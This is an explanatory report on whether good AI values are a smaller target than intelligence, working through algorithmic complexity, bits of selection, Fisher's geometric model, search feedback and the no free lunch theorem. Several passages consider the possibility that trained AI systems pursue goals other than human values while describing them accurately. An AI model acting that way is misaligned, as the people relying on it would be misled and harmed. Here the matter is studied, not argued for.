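# Why one particular complicated outcome is hard to hit in a high-dimensional space

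## What does it mean that a particular complicated outcome is hard to hit?

The claim that a particular complicated outcome is hard to hit is an argument about chance and search, used in debates over whether artificial intelligence will do what people want. Someone who types ten letters at random will almost always produce a jumble, but has only one chance in about 141 trillion of producing the particular jumble HCHPWTRSCK. Each of the ten letters is a degree of freedom, meaning a quantity that can vary independently of the others. A space with many degrees of freedom is high-dimensional. The target is the set of outcomes that count as success, and it may be a single point, as here, or a wide region.

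In debates about AI, the target is a system with good values. Researchers call the problem of building such a system "alignment." The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole.

Joe Rogero (2025) writes that one can probably get something arbitrarily complicated if one does not care what it is, but that it is "hard to land on one particular complicated thing" when a great many quantities can vary independently. The claim appears in *Good is a smaller target than smart*, posted on 3 October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The post is the first in a sequence called *Against Muddling Through*, which grew out of Rogero's replies to reviews of *If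 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Rogero split a layered case into seven short arguments so that readers could point to the one they reject. Together, the arguments lead to the prediction that nobody will get docile, brilliant AIs before solving alignment.

### Rogero's argument

Rogero starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can pursue virtually any goal however intelligent it is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph where every point is a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except that they don't care at all about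 pain on a future Tuesday. Bostrom grants that such a person may be irrational, but they could still plan extremely well. An AI could likewise plan extremely well and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only logical possibility. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. Nor does it imply that goals are random. If designers know how to set a goal, an observer who knows the designers can predict it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in the same modest form, saying that training a very capable system does not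 guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

Some critics reject even the separation of the two axes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis takes from classical decision theory an assumption that real minds do not meet, that what an agent knows is independent of what it wants. On this view, perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is a fair point about how minds arise, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about logical possibility. It also doesn't show that the values would be human ones, since what an octopus learns depends on its needs too.

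Rogero accepts that the orthogonality thesis alone does not establish which goals are likely, and uses algorithmic complexity to address that question. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A long run of ABABAB has low complexity because a short program can repeat AB as often as necessary. A program that prints a jumble such as HCHPWTRSCK more or less has to contain the whole string. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on the object. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the complexity of every object. Compressing a text gives an upper bound on its complexity, but we may never learn whether a shorter program exists.

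Rogero writes that the difficulty of finding a specific concept, or of building it into an AI, "seems likely to scale" with the concept's algorithmic complexity. A specific complicated thing takes more optimisation pressure, meaning more searching and selecting, than a specific simple one. The sentence about landing on one particular complicated thing clarifies that the difficulty lies in hitting a specific target, since complicated things in general are common and easy to produce.

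Rogero argues that competence at steering the world is fundamentally simple: search the possible actions, find those that maximise some function X in expectation, and take them. Real implementations are large, and language models needed billions of parameters before they began to look clever, but the general method can be described briefly. By contrast, Rogero describes having values that are a messy collection of overlapping and often conflicting drives, and would be astonished if they fitted into a handful of pages.

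Human kindness is an example of a value that could vary in many ways. *Niceness is unnatural*, a forum essay, lists settings that every cooperative creature must have, such as how much of another's aims it adopts as its own, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and where tolerance turns into friendship. Humans have one combination of these settings, and a creature with a different combination might cooperate well and still seem cold or alien to them. In Rogero's recipe for competence, the function X can be almost anything. A good AI is a smaller target than a smart one because its X must be close to what people care about.

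Rogero does not present this as proof that alignment will fail, and lists points where a reader might disagree. Algorithmic complexity may not constrain machine learning as the argument assumes. Competence in the real world may be less compressible than human values. Developers might also aim for something other than goodness, such as obedience or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), though Rogero expects any such target worth hitting to be small too.

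### How training sets the weights of a network

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, and the network multiplies the number passing along the connection by that weight. The model's parameters are these weights and some other learned numbers, which this report will also call weights. They determine how the network turns an input into an output. A network that translates French will produce noise if you change enough of its weights.

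Parameter space is the space of all possible settings of a network's weights, with one dimension per weight. The parameter space of a toy network with two weights is like a sheet of paper, where each point represents one complete network. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its parameter space has 2.8 trillion dimensions, and the finished model is a single point in it.

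To find that point, developers first choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. They do not try points at random. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it assigns probability p to the piece that comes next, the loss on that example is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Averaging over many examples gives every point in parameter space a loss, as every point on a map has a height.

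Gradient descent is the method of walking downhill on this map. For each weight w, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss in the direction of that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer adjusts all the weights together, takes a fresh batch of examples, and repeats this many times. Developers use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same. They choose the data, the loss and the rule for taking steps, but not the final weights, and they mostly could not say what an individual weight is for.

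For the most capable models, training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, using much less computing power and much more human labour. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or they may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they dislike. Much of the practical work on alignment happens during post-training.

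Rogero's sentence doesn't specify which space it is about. It could be the space of goals or behaviours, where human values would be one region among very many, or it could be parameter space, where training adjusts the network's weights. Many points in parameter space can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights involved to new positions but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and a large network has an enormous number of such rearrangements. Some behaviours may also take up far more of parameter space than others, so a target that looks tiny on a list of possible goals need not be equally tiny in parameter space.

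### Counting, searching and predicting

The sentence can express three different claims, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

As a claim about counting, "a particular complicated outcome is hard to hit" means that a target which makes up a small share of a large space is rare among the possibilities. This is certain because it is arithmetic, but it has less to do with complication than the wording suggests. A random typist is exactly as unlikely to produce ABABABABAB as HCHPWTRSCK. Either string is rare because someone picked it beforehand from a great many. The claim applies only when the target is small. "Any ten letters without an obvious pattern" is also a target, and a random typist hits it nearly every time. We can't determine by counting whether good values are more like one string or a large family of strings, because that depends on the values themselves.

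The sentence can also mean that a particular complicated target takes a lot of work to find. How much work depends on what the searcher knows at the start and learns from each failure. Suppose a lock has ten wheels with 26 letters each. If it opens only when all ten are right and gives no other sign, a thief may need 141 trillion tries. If each wheel clicks on reaching its letter, the thief needs at most 260. A thief who has found the combination on a slip of paper needs only one try.

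Rogero's link between difficulty and algorithmic complexity depends on how the search is done. It holds for a searcher who tries computer programs from shortest to longest, because they will reach a program that prints a thousand repetitions of AB long before one that prints a particular jumble of the same length. A random typist is equally unlikely to type either string, so the link doesn't hold in that case. We would have to study gradient descent to find out whether it resembles either kind of search.

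The third claim is a prediction that developers who train AI systems by present methods will probably fail to give them good values. This claim needs the most support. Anyone who makes it has to assume that human values are complicated, that an approximate version of them would not be good enough, that the training data and the loss do not guide the weights to the right region, and that developers will not notice and correct the failure in time.

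Counting possible outcomes doesn't show how likely training is to reach a particular one. English, for example, is full of irregular verbs and idioms that might have turned out otherwise, and hardly any setting of a network's weights produces it. Yet the leading language models write it fluently, because vast numbers of examples push the weights towards it. Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that training exposes AI systems directly to human values, and that researchers can penalise a system when it acts against them. The researcher known as Davidad goes further in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, arguing that recent frontier models have grasped what it means to be good and do not merely mirror human values.

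The comparison with English is imperfect because a model that can describe human values accurately may still act on something else, whereas a model that produces fluent English is already fluent. Rogero's case for the prediction therefore rests on further arguments in *Against Muddling Through*, including that goodness is harder to achieve than competence and that AI companies lack the tools to correct their course. Rogero calls the size of the target a background assumption and considers the difficulty of achieving goodness in practice a much more relevant question.

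## How much harder is one particular outcome than any complicated outcome?

Bits of selection measure how small a target is. If a random draw lands in the target with probability p, hitting the target takes −log₂ p bits. A target that covers half of the possibilities takes one bit, a quarter takes two, and each further bit halves the share. One chance in a million is about 20 bits. Bits add when targets are independent, so hitting both a 5-bit target and a 7-bit target takes 12 bits.

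HCHPWTRSCK is one of 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters. Each letter takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits to specify, so the string takes about 47 bits. METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*, has 28 characters including spaces. There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, strings of that length made from 26 letters and a space, so the line takes about 133 bits to specify. A computer that generated a billion random strings per second would take about 39 hours on average to produce the ten-letter string. It would take about 4 × 10²³ years to produce the line from *Hamlet*, some 27 trillion times the age of the universe.

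These numbers measure how rare an outcome is, not how much effort it takes to reach. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed applying the same measure to minds. It is the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the mind achieved, converted to bits. One reader objected that the figure leaves out the number of attempts. Yudkowsky told another reader that he meant only to measure the size of the target, not to describe how any particular kind of search would reach it.

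### Nearly every long string is complicated

Algorithmic complexity gives "any complicated outcome" an exact meaning. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string outputs it. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, which we can prove just by counting the available programs.

Take strings of n binary digits, each 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ of them. Programs are also strings of binary digits, so there is at most one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. The number of programs shorter than n − c digits is at most

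1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are more than c digits shorter than those strings. Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of strings that have such a program is less than 2⁻ᶜ. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 digits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 digits shorter. For strings of 1,000 digits, fewer than one in 10³⁰ has a program that is more than a tenth shorter. These limits hold for every programming language.

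A person who flips a coin 1,000 times will therefore almost certainly produce a complicated string, but a program with no source of randomness can't do the same on demand. If a short program could output an incompressible string of any requested length, the program and the length would together be a short description of the string, so the string would be compressible.

With 1,000 coin flips, getting some string that no program shorter than 990 binary digits can output has an improbability of less than 0.002 bits, where each bit halves the probability, compared with 1,000 bits for getting one particular string.

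### A complicated target need not be small

The 1,000 bits don't depend on how complicated the particular string is, because coin flips, like a random typist, are as unlikely to produce a given simple string as a given jumbled one. A target that is a region can even have a very long description and still be easy to hit. Suppose someone picks a jumbled list of positions in a sequence of 1,000 coin flips, and success means an even number of heads at those positions. Describing this target takes about 1,000 binary digits, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. But half of all sequences succeed, so the difficulty of hitting it is only one bit.

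| Target for 1,000 coin flips | Digits needed to describe the target | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| All tails | Few | 1,000 |
| One jumble, chosen beforehand | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An even number of heads at a jumbled list of positions | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Any sequence that no program shorter than 990 digits can output | Few | Less than 0.002 |

So even if human values have no short description, as Rogero argues, it doesn't follow that they are a small target.

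### The coding theorem

An outcome's complexity affects its probability when chance picks the program instead of the output. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with monkeys at keyboards in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. If a keyboard has M keys, a monkey that types N characters at random will produce any given text of that length with probability 1/Mᴺ. Suppose a computer then runs whatever the monkey types as a program. A 21-character command can make it print 01 five hundred times, so the chance of that 1,000-digit string is at least 1/M²¹, compared with 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ if the monkey had to type it out. A typical string of 1,000 digits can't be produced by such a short program.

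Suppose a fair coin decides each binary digit of a program, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so that it is always clear where a program ends. The coin then produces a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). In *Algorithmic probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) write m(x) for the probability of an output x, which is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that output x.

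The shortest of those programs has length K(x), the algorithmic complexity of x, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). It is harder to show that m(x) can't be much larger. An output might have had so many longer programs that together they far outweighed the shortest one. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that this doesn't happen. Roughly, if an output has a high total probability, it is possible to give it a short codeword, and a fixed decoding program plus that codeword is then a short program for the output. The result is the coding theorem:

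m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor that does not depend on x

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that, for this process, the bits of selection for a single output equal its algorithmic complexity to within a constant. Rogero's link between difficulty and complexity therefore also holds for a search that draws programs at random.

Even when a map is biased towards simple outputs, the typical output need not be simple. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) note in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that a particular simple output can be exponentially more likely than a particular complicated one, while complicated outputs are still more likely as a group because there may be many more of them.

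It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to natural processes. Nobody can compute K(x) in general, the constant factor is unknown and may be large, and most natural processes can't run arbitrary programs. Dingle and colleagues therefore derived a weaker bound for any rule that turns inputs into outputs:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the chance that a random input produces x, K̃(x) is an estimate of complexity from a compression method, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule. The bound applies when the rule has a short description, there are far more inputs than outputs, and some further conditions hold. The group tested it on several systems. RNA is a chain molecule that folds according to its sequence of letters. For chains of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folded shapes accounted for half of all sequences, and the likely shapes were simple. In a model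 of the daily rhythm of living cells, 2% of the outputs accounted for half of the inputs, and the likely outputs again tended to be simple.

One test used a rule that takes a long description because it was built from a grid of random numbers. This rule also favoured a few outputs heavily, but they were not especially simple, so a strong bias towards some outputs doesn't guarantee a bias towards simple ones. The formula also gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a particular simple output may still be rare.

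The effect can be very strong where it occurs. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made from 16 square tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the simulation treated all as equally fit. The 17 most symmetric shapes make up just over a millionth of the possibilities, but they accounted for about 30% of the outcomes. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks among the systems in which researchers have observed simplicity bias, though how much this affects training is a separate question.

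### When many outcomes count as success

Most practical targets contain more than one acceptable outcome. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak introduced a measure for such cases called functional information. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it in terms of a task and a required level of performance E. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well, the functional information is

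I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

This is the number of bits of selection for the region "works at least this well".

The simplest example from Hazen and colleagues is a message of exactly ten letters that must bring the fire brigade to Main Street. FIREONMAIN and MAINSTFIRE would work, and some misspellings probably would too. They guess that about 1,000 strings would get a quick response, so hitting any one of them takes about 37 bits (they give 36). Hitting one exact string takes 47 bits, 10 more. If the sender will settle for a less certain response, vaguer messages such as FIREHELPME also count, and the number of bits falls further.

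A higher standard can be much harder to meet by chance. Hazen and colleagues report an experiment on RNA strands that bind to a small molecule called GTP. Strands that bound ten times as strongly were about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences, a difference of about 10 bits.

Some targets that sound demanding, however, are easy to hit. Hazen and colleagues generated millions of random programs in Avida, a virtual world whose "organisms" are small computer programs. Among programs with roughly a hundred instructions, about one in a thousand could perform at least one operation of logic or arithmetic, so hitting that target takes only 10 bits of information. One reason is that several unrelated methods can do the same thing, and each extra method enlarges the target. In Avida, for example, one way to subtract takes five instructions, and a quite different way takes ten. As the required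 performance rises, a whole family of solutions can reach its limit and no longer qualify. The researchers think this explains the sudden jumps they saw in the number of bits required.

F(E) is hard to find because calculating it exactly requires listing every possible configuration and measuring how well each one works. Hazen and colleagues admit that this is hard to do in many systems, and even their fire-brigade figure relies on a guess. Nobody has made such a count for the possible goals of an AI system, so we don't know how many bits of selection good values would require.

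### What each extra dimension adds

A target can quickly become harder to hit as the number of quantities that must all come out right increases. Suppose each quantity has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all n are right is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 quantities, 0.003% for 100, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for 1,000. Each quantity adds only 0.15 bits, but 1,000 of them add up to 152 bits, more than the line from *Hamlet*. For an even chance of getting all 1,000 right, each would have to be right 99.93% of the time.

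This calculation depends heavily on the requirement that all 1,000 quantities be right. If only 850 had to be right, the same 90% chance for each would make success almost certain. Anyone who uses this calculation has to show that a few errors would ruin the result.

Geometry gives similar results when small errors add up. Draw the largest circle that fits inside a square, and it covers 79% of the area. The largest ball inside a cube fills 52% of the volume. In n dimensions, the share is

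π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(n/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of n/2 when n is even. The share falls to 0.25% in 10 dimensions and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ in 100.

Suppose each coordinate of a point in the cube is a random number between −1 and 1. The point lies in the ball if the squares of its coordinates add up to no more than 1. Each square averages one third, so the sum averages 1 in three dimensions and about 33 in 100 dimensions. A point can be within range on every coordinate and still be far from the centre, because many small deviations add up.

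### Fisher's geometric model

Random draws from the whole space are a poor model of how complicated things usually arise. Organisms, for example, evolve through small changes to something that already works. In 1930 the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher asked how often a random change would improve an organism. He represented the organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent trait. One point is the best combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction.

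Suppose the organism is at distance z from the optimum, and let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines,

new distance² = z² − 2zr cos θ + r²

The mutation helps if the new squared distance is less than z², which happens when cos θ is greater than r/2z. In three dimensions, cos θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the chance of improvement is ½(1 − r/2z), which is Fisher's formula.

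In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any line fixed beforehand. The squares of the n components of a random direction of length 1 must add up to 1, so cos² θ averages only 1/n. Multiplying cos θ by √n gives a quantity that approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of improvement is then

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. The simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) show that the bell curve is a very good approximation from about ten dimensions upwards. The formula gives these chances for mutations of two sizes:

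| Number of traits, n | Change of one fifth of the distance to the optimum | Change of one fiftieth of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 38% |
| 10,000 | About 10⁻²³ | 16% |

As the number of traits grows, the chance that a large change is an improvement falls toward zero, while a very small change keeps a chance of nearly one half. Making changes ten times smaller offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of traits. The formula also implies that improvement gets harder near the optimum, where z is small. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, reviews experiments that fit this pattern. In viruses that infect bacteria, up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while researchers detected no beneficial mutations in the fittest strains.

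Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small steps, but he overlooked that a mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears by chance before it can spread. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later identified this problem, and Orr (2000) built on his work in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* to calculate how fast a population's fitness rises. For mutations of a given size, the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of independent traits, so a species with ten times as many traits adapts at most a tenth as fast.

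Orr called this the "cost of complexity", and it is larger than Fisher's analysis suggested because additional traits slow adaptation in more than one way. Fewer mutations help, and those that do move the organism a shorter distance towards the optimum, so they are less likely to survive and spread. When one does spread, the population gains less from it. Smaller mutations are more likely to help, but they don't restore the speed of adaptation.

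Evidence from living species partly supports this. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) compared yeast, fruit flies and house mice, and found slower adaptation in the more complex organisms. Three species are a small sample, however, and the pattern within each genome was less straightforward. Adaptation tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate constraint, where a typical mutation is neither almost harmless nor extremely damaging.

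The model also assumes that the direction of each change is random. Gradient descent calculates the downhill direction before each step, so Fisher's odds don't apply to it directly.

### Correlated and irrelevant dimensions

The calculations with 0.9ⁿ assumed that the quantities vary independently. If they don't, the chance that ten quantities, each right 90% of the time, are all right together can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if a single cause makes them all right or wrong together, 0% if exactly one fails each time, and 35% if they are independent. Similarly, if 1,000 quantities form ten independent blocks, and everything in a block is right or wrong together, the chance that all are right is 35% instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

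Some dimensions may not matter at all. A letter to the fire brigade can come in any colour of ink. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions that matter for success, and it can be much smaller than the number of quantities that vary. For Fisher's model, Tenaillon gives the formula

effective dimension = n / (1 + CV²)

Each direction gets a weight that reflects both how much mutations vary along it and how strongly fitness depends on it. CV is the standard deviation of these weights divided by their average. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the effective dimension equals the actual number of dimensions. If 10 of 1,000 directions have weight 1 and the other 990 have weight 0.01, the effective dimension is about 39. With 39 equal dimensions, a change one fifth as large as the distance to the optimum helps about 27% of the time, compared with 0.08% for 1,000.

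Estimates for real organisms are low but inconsistent. Tenaillon lists values from one method of 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for a small worm. Other methods give 9 and 26 for the bacterium *E. coli*, and 10 and 40 for two viruses. A virus probably doesn't have more independent traits than a worm, and half a dimension makes no literal sense. Tenaillon suggests that the lowest figures may reflect how many traits a single mutation affects, which can be far fewer than the organism has.

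That distinction weakens Orr's result but doesn't remove it. Orr's calculation assumes that every mutation affects every trait, whereas large studies of gene function suggest that most mutations affect only a few. In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) altered Fisher's model in several ways that might reduce or remove the cost, including dividing the traits into separate modules. Tenaillon, drawing partly on their work, concludes that some cost always seems to remain, because only a limited share of mutations can point towards the optimum when there are many dimensions.

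A low effective dimension does not always make a target easier to reach. If traits can change only in fixed combinations, and none of those combinations leads towards the target, the target may be out of reach however few combinations there are. But Yıldırım and James cite experiments in which mutations that affected many traits sped up adaptation, apparently because their effects were aligned in a helpful direction.

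The effective dimension also depends on the task. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard and colleagues (2011) evolved small artificial neural networks of different sizes to reproduce simple and more intricate mathematical curves. According to Tenaillon's account, the effective dimension was more closely related to the difficulty of the curve than to the size of the network.

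## How do search processes reach specific targets at all?

Blind guessing has no realistic chance of producing the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from *Hamlet*, or most proteins in a living cell. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a short computer program to show why this does not count against evolution. The program, described in *The Blind Watchmaker*, starts from a random jumble of letters and reaches the line within minutes by using feedback from each attempt to make the next one.

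### The weasel program

The effect of feedback is easiest to calculate for a simplified version. Someone types 28 random characters, learns which of them are right, keeps those, and types a new random character in every other place. A wrong place has a 1 in 27 chance of coming right in each round, so it is still wrong after t rounds with probability (26/27)ᵗ. The chance that all 28 places are right by then is

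(1 − (26/27)ᵗ)²⁸

This passes one half at round 99, and the average number of rounds is about 105. A simpler estimate is close to that average. When k places are still wrong, the next one takes about 27/k rounds to come right, so the total is 27 × (1/28 + 1/27 + … + 1/2 + 1), or about 106. The last three letters take nearly half of that time. A typist who never repeated a failed character in the same place would finish in 27 rounds at most. Retyping all 28 characters at random each time would take about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ tries on average.

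Dawkins's own program makes many copies of the current phrase with occasional random errors, picks the copy that most resembles the target, and breeds from that one. It doesn't lock correct letters in place, so a copy can lose a letter that was already right, but this rarely sets the search back. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a copy of a phrase with 27 correct letters keeps them all about a quarter of the time, so a batch of 100 copies will almost certainly include some that lose none. The run that Dawkins printed reached the target in 43 generations. That is fewer than 105, but each generation tests many phrases.

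Critics object that the programmer has put the answer into the program. Dawkins agreed that this makes the program a misleading picture of evolution, which has no distant goal and favours whatever survives and reproduces now. In a later book he preferred programs that evolve spider webs and score each web by the flies it would catch. Those programs contain no ideal web, although a person still had to write the scoring rule.

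The objection is right about where the information comes from, but it does not explain the gap between 105 and 10⁴⁰. A computer that checks random strings against the line from *Hamlet* also stores the line, but it is slow because each comparison provides almost no information.

### All-or-nothing feedback

Suppose the typist learns only whether the whole line is right. The typist then has no reason to keep any part of a phrase, even one with 27 of its 28 characters correct. Dawkins's program would do no better than random typing, because all the copies would get the same score until one happened to be perfect. The best strategy is to avoid repeating a guess, which only halves the average number of tries.

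Intermediate kinds of feedback make a large difference. The table gives the average number of rounds when the typist learns which blocks of letters are entirely right, keeps those, and retypes the others at random.

| What the typist learns in each round | Average number of rounds | Time at a billion rounds per second |
|---|---|---|
| Which letters are right | 105 | About a ten-millionth of a second |
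| Which of four blocks of 7 letters are right | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 22 seconds |
| Which of two blocks of 14 letters are right | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 5,200 years |
| Whether the whole line is right | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10²³ years |

The target takes 133 bits of selection in every row. What changes is how much the typist learns per round. If an answer is "yes" with probability p, it carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

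bits of information. For one letter, with p = 1/27, that is 0.23 bits, so the answers for all 28 letters in the first round carry about 6.4 bits. A single answer about the whole line carries about 10⁻³⁸ bits.

A milder form of the problem arises when developers train language models with rewards for right answers only. Some methods make random changes to copies of a model and compare the copies' scores. If two copies score the same, the comparison doesn't show which change was better. If each copy independently solves a problem with probability a, the two tie with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 50% when a is one half and 98% when a is one in a hundred. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) derives a fuller formula that allows for the number of problems in each step and for correlation between the copies' answers. Its predictions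 for a set of school mathematics problems were off by only 0.02 on average. A model that never succeeds gets no guidance from such rewards, so developers must start with one that sometimes succeeds or give partial credit.

### No free lunch

Feedback helps a search only if the results so far contain clues about what to try next. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no free lunch theorem, which implies that past results contain no such clues when averaged over all possible problems. A "problem" here is any assignment of scores to the points of a search space, and the average gives every assignment equal weight. On average, every search method that never revisits a point performs exactly as well as random guessing.

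For example, eight closed boxes that each hold a 0 or a 1 have 256 possible arrangements. If a searcher opens three boxes and finds a 1 in each, 32 arrangements remain possible, and any given unopened box holds a 1 in exactly half of them. The split would be the same if the three boxes had held 0s.

The theorem rules out a method that is best for everything, since whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on others. It does not imply that a method will do badly on the problems people actually give it. Nearly all possible assignments of scores to points are patternless, for the same reason that nearly all long strings are incompressible, so one point's score does not help predict the scores of its neighbours. Real problems usually have more structure. In the weasel program, for example, changing one letter of a phrase changes the number of correct letters by at most one.

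Critics of the theorem have long complained that real problems do not come from an even spread over all possible ones. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, answers with a result about how many problems can suit a given method, whatever their probabilities. Take every possible target of a given size, paired with every possible set of clues up to some length. Let p be the chance that one blind guess hits the target. The share of these problems on which the method's average guess succeeds with probability at least q is then no more than

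p / q

The proof averages the method's success over every possible target position while the clues stay fixed. That average is exactly p, the chance that a blind guess succeeds, so the method can't reach a success chance of q on more than p/q of the cases. For example, when a blind guess has a one in a million chance, a method can reach 50% on at most two problems in a million. Equivalently, a method can gain b bits over blind guessing on at most 2⁻ᵇ of all problems.

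Favourable problems are rare as a share of all possible problems, but that share is not the probability of encountering one. The possible problems include every one whose clues are unrelated to the target or point away from it. If the problems that arise in practice mostly have clues that point toward the target, a method can succeed nearly every time, even though favourable problems are a small share of the possible ones. Montañez accepts this, and notes that objective functions and targets are often related because people define the target as whatever scores above some threshold.

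A further theorem in the same paper covers this case. It limits the success of the average guess to

(I + D + 1) / B

B is the number of bits of selection the target requires, I is the number of bits the clues carry about the target, D measures how predictable the target was beforehand, and the 1 allows for luck. In one of Montañez's examples, a learner must label 100 items "yes" or "no" and may get up to ten wrong. That target requires about 56 bits (the paper gives 59). If every answer key is equally likely and the training examples carry 28 bits about the right one, the chance of success can't be much above one half.

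The limit is loose. With no clues, it still allows a 1 in 56 chance of success, while a blind guess would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ tries. It is also only an upper bound, and for any given problem and set of clues, most possible search methods would use the clues poorly.

### Random proteins that bind ATP

Blind search can work if the target is wide enough and the searcher can make trillions of guesses. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, tested this with proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They made 6 × 10¹² random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and looked for any that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

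Each protein stayed attached to the strand of messenger RNA that encoded it. The researchers exposed the proteins to ATP fixed in place, washed away those that did not stick, released those that did, and copied their genetic material to make the next batch. The share that stuck rose from 0.1% to 6.2% over eight rounds. Four families of proteins remained, with no apparent relation to each other or to any known biological protein.

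This work led to an estimate that about 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins of this length binds ATP. At that rate, the library should have held around 60 binders, so the procedure presumably lost most of them. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, also points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to bind ATP. Proteins that can bind ATP without RNA may therefore be rarer than 1 in 10¹¹.

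Repeated selection only made rare successes common enough to detect, and did not guide the choice of the original proteins. The researchers then introduced mutations and selected again, which is closer to what the weasel program does. Afterward, 34% of the proteins bound ATP, and the best held it about 300 times as tightly as a binder from before the mutations.

An estimated one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids binds ATP. There are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible chains of that length, so if the estimate is right, some 10⁹³ of them bind ATP. Finding any one of these takes about 37 bits of selection, while finding a particular chain named in advance takes 346. A library of about 6 × 10¹² random chains would have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁹² of containing that particular chain.

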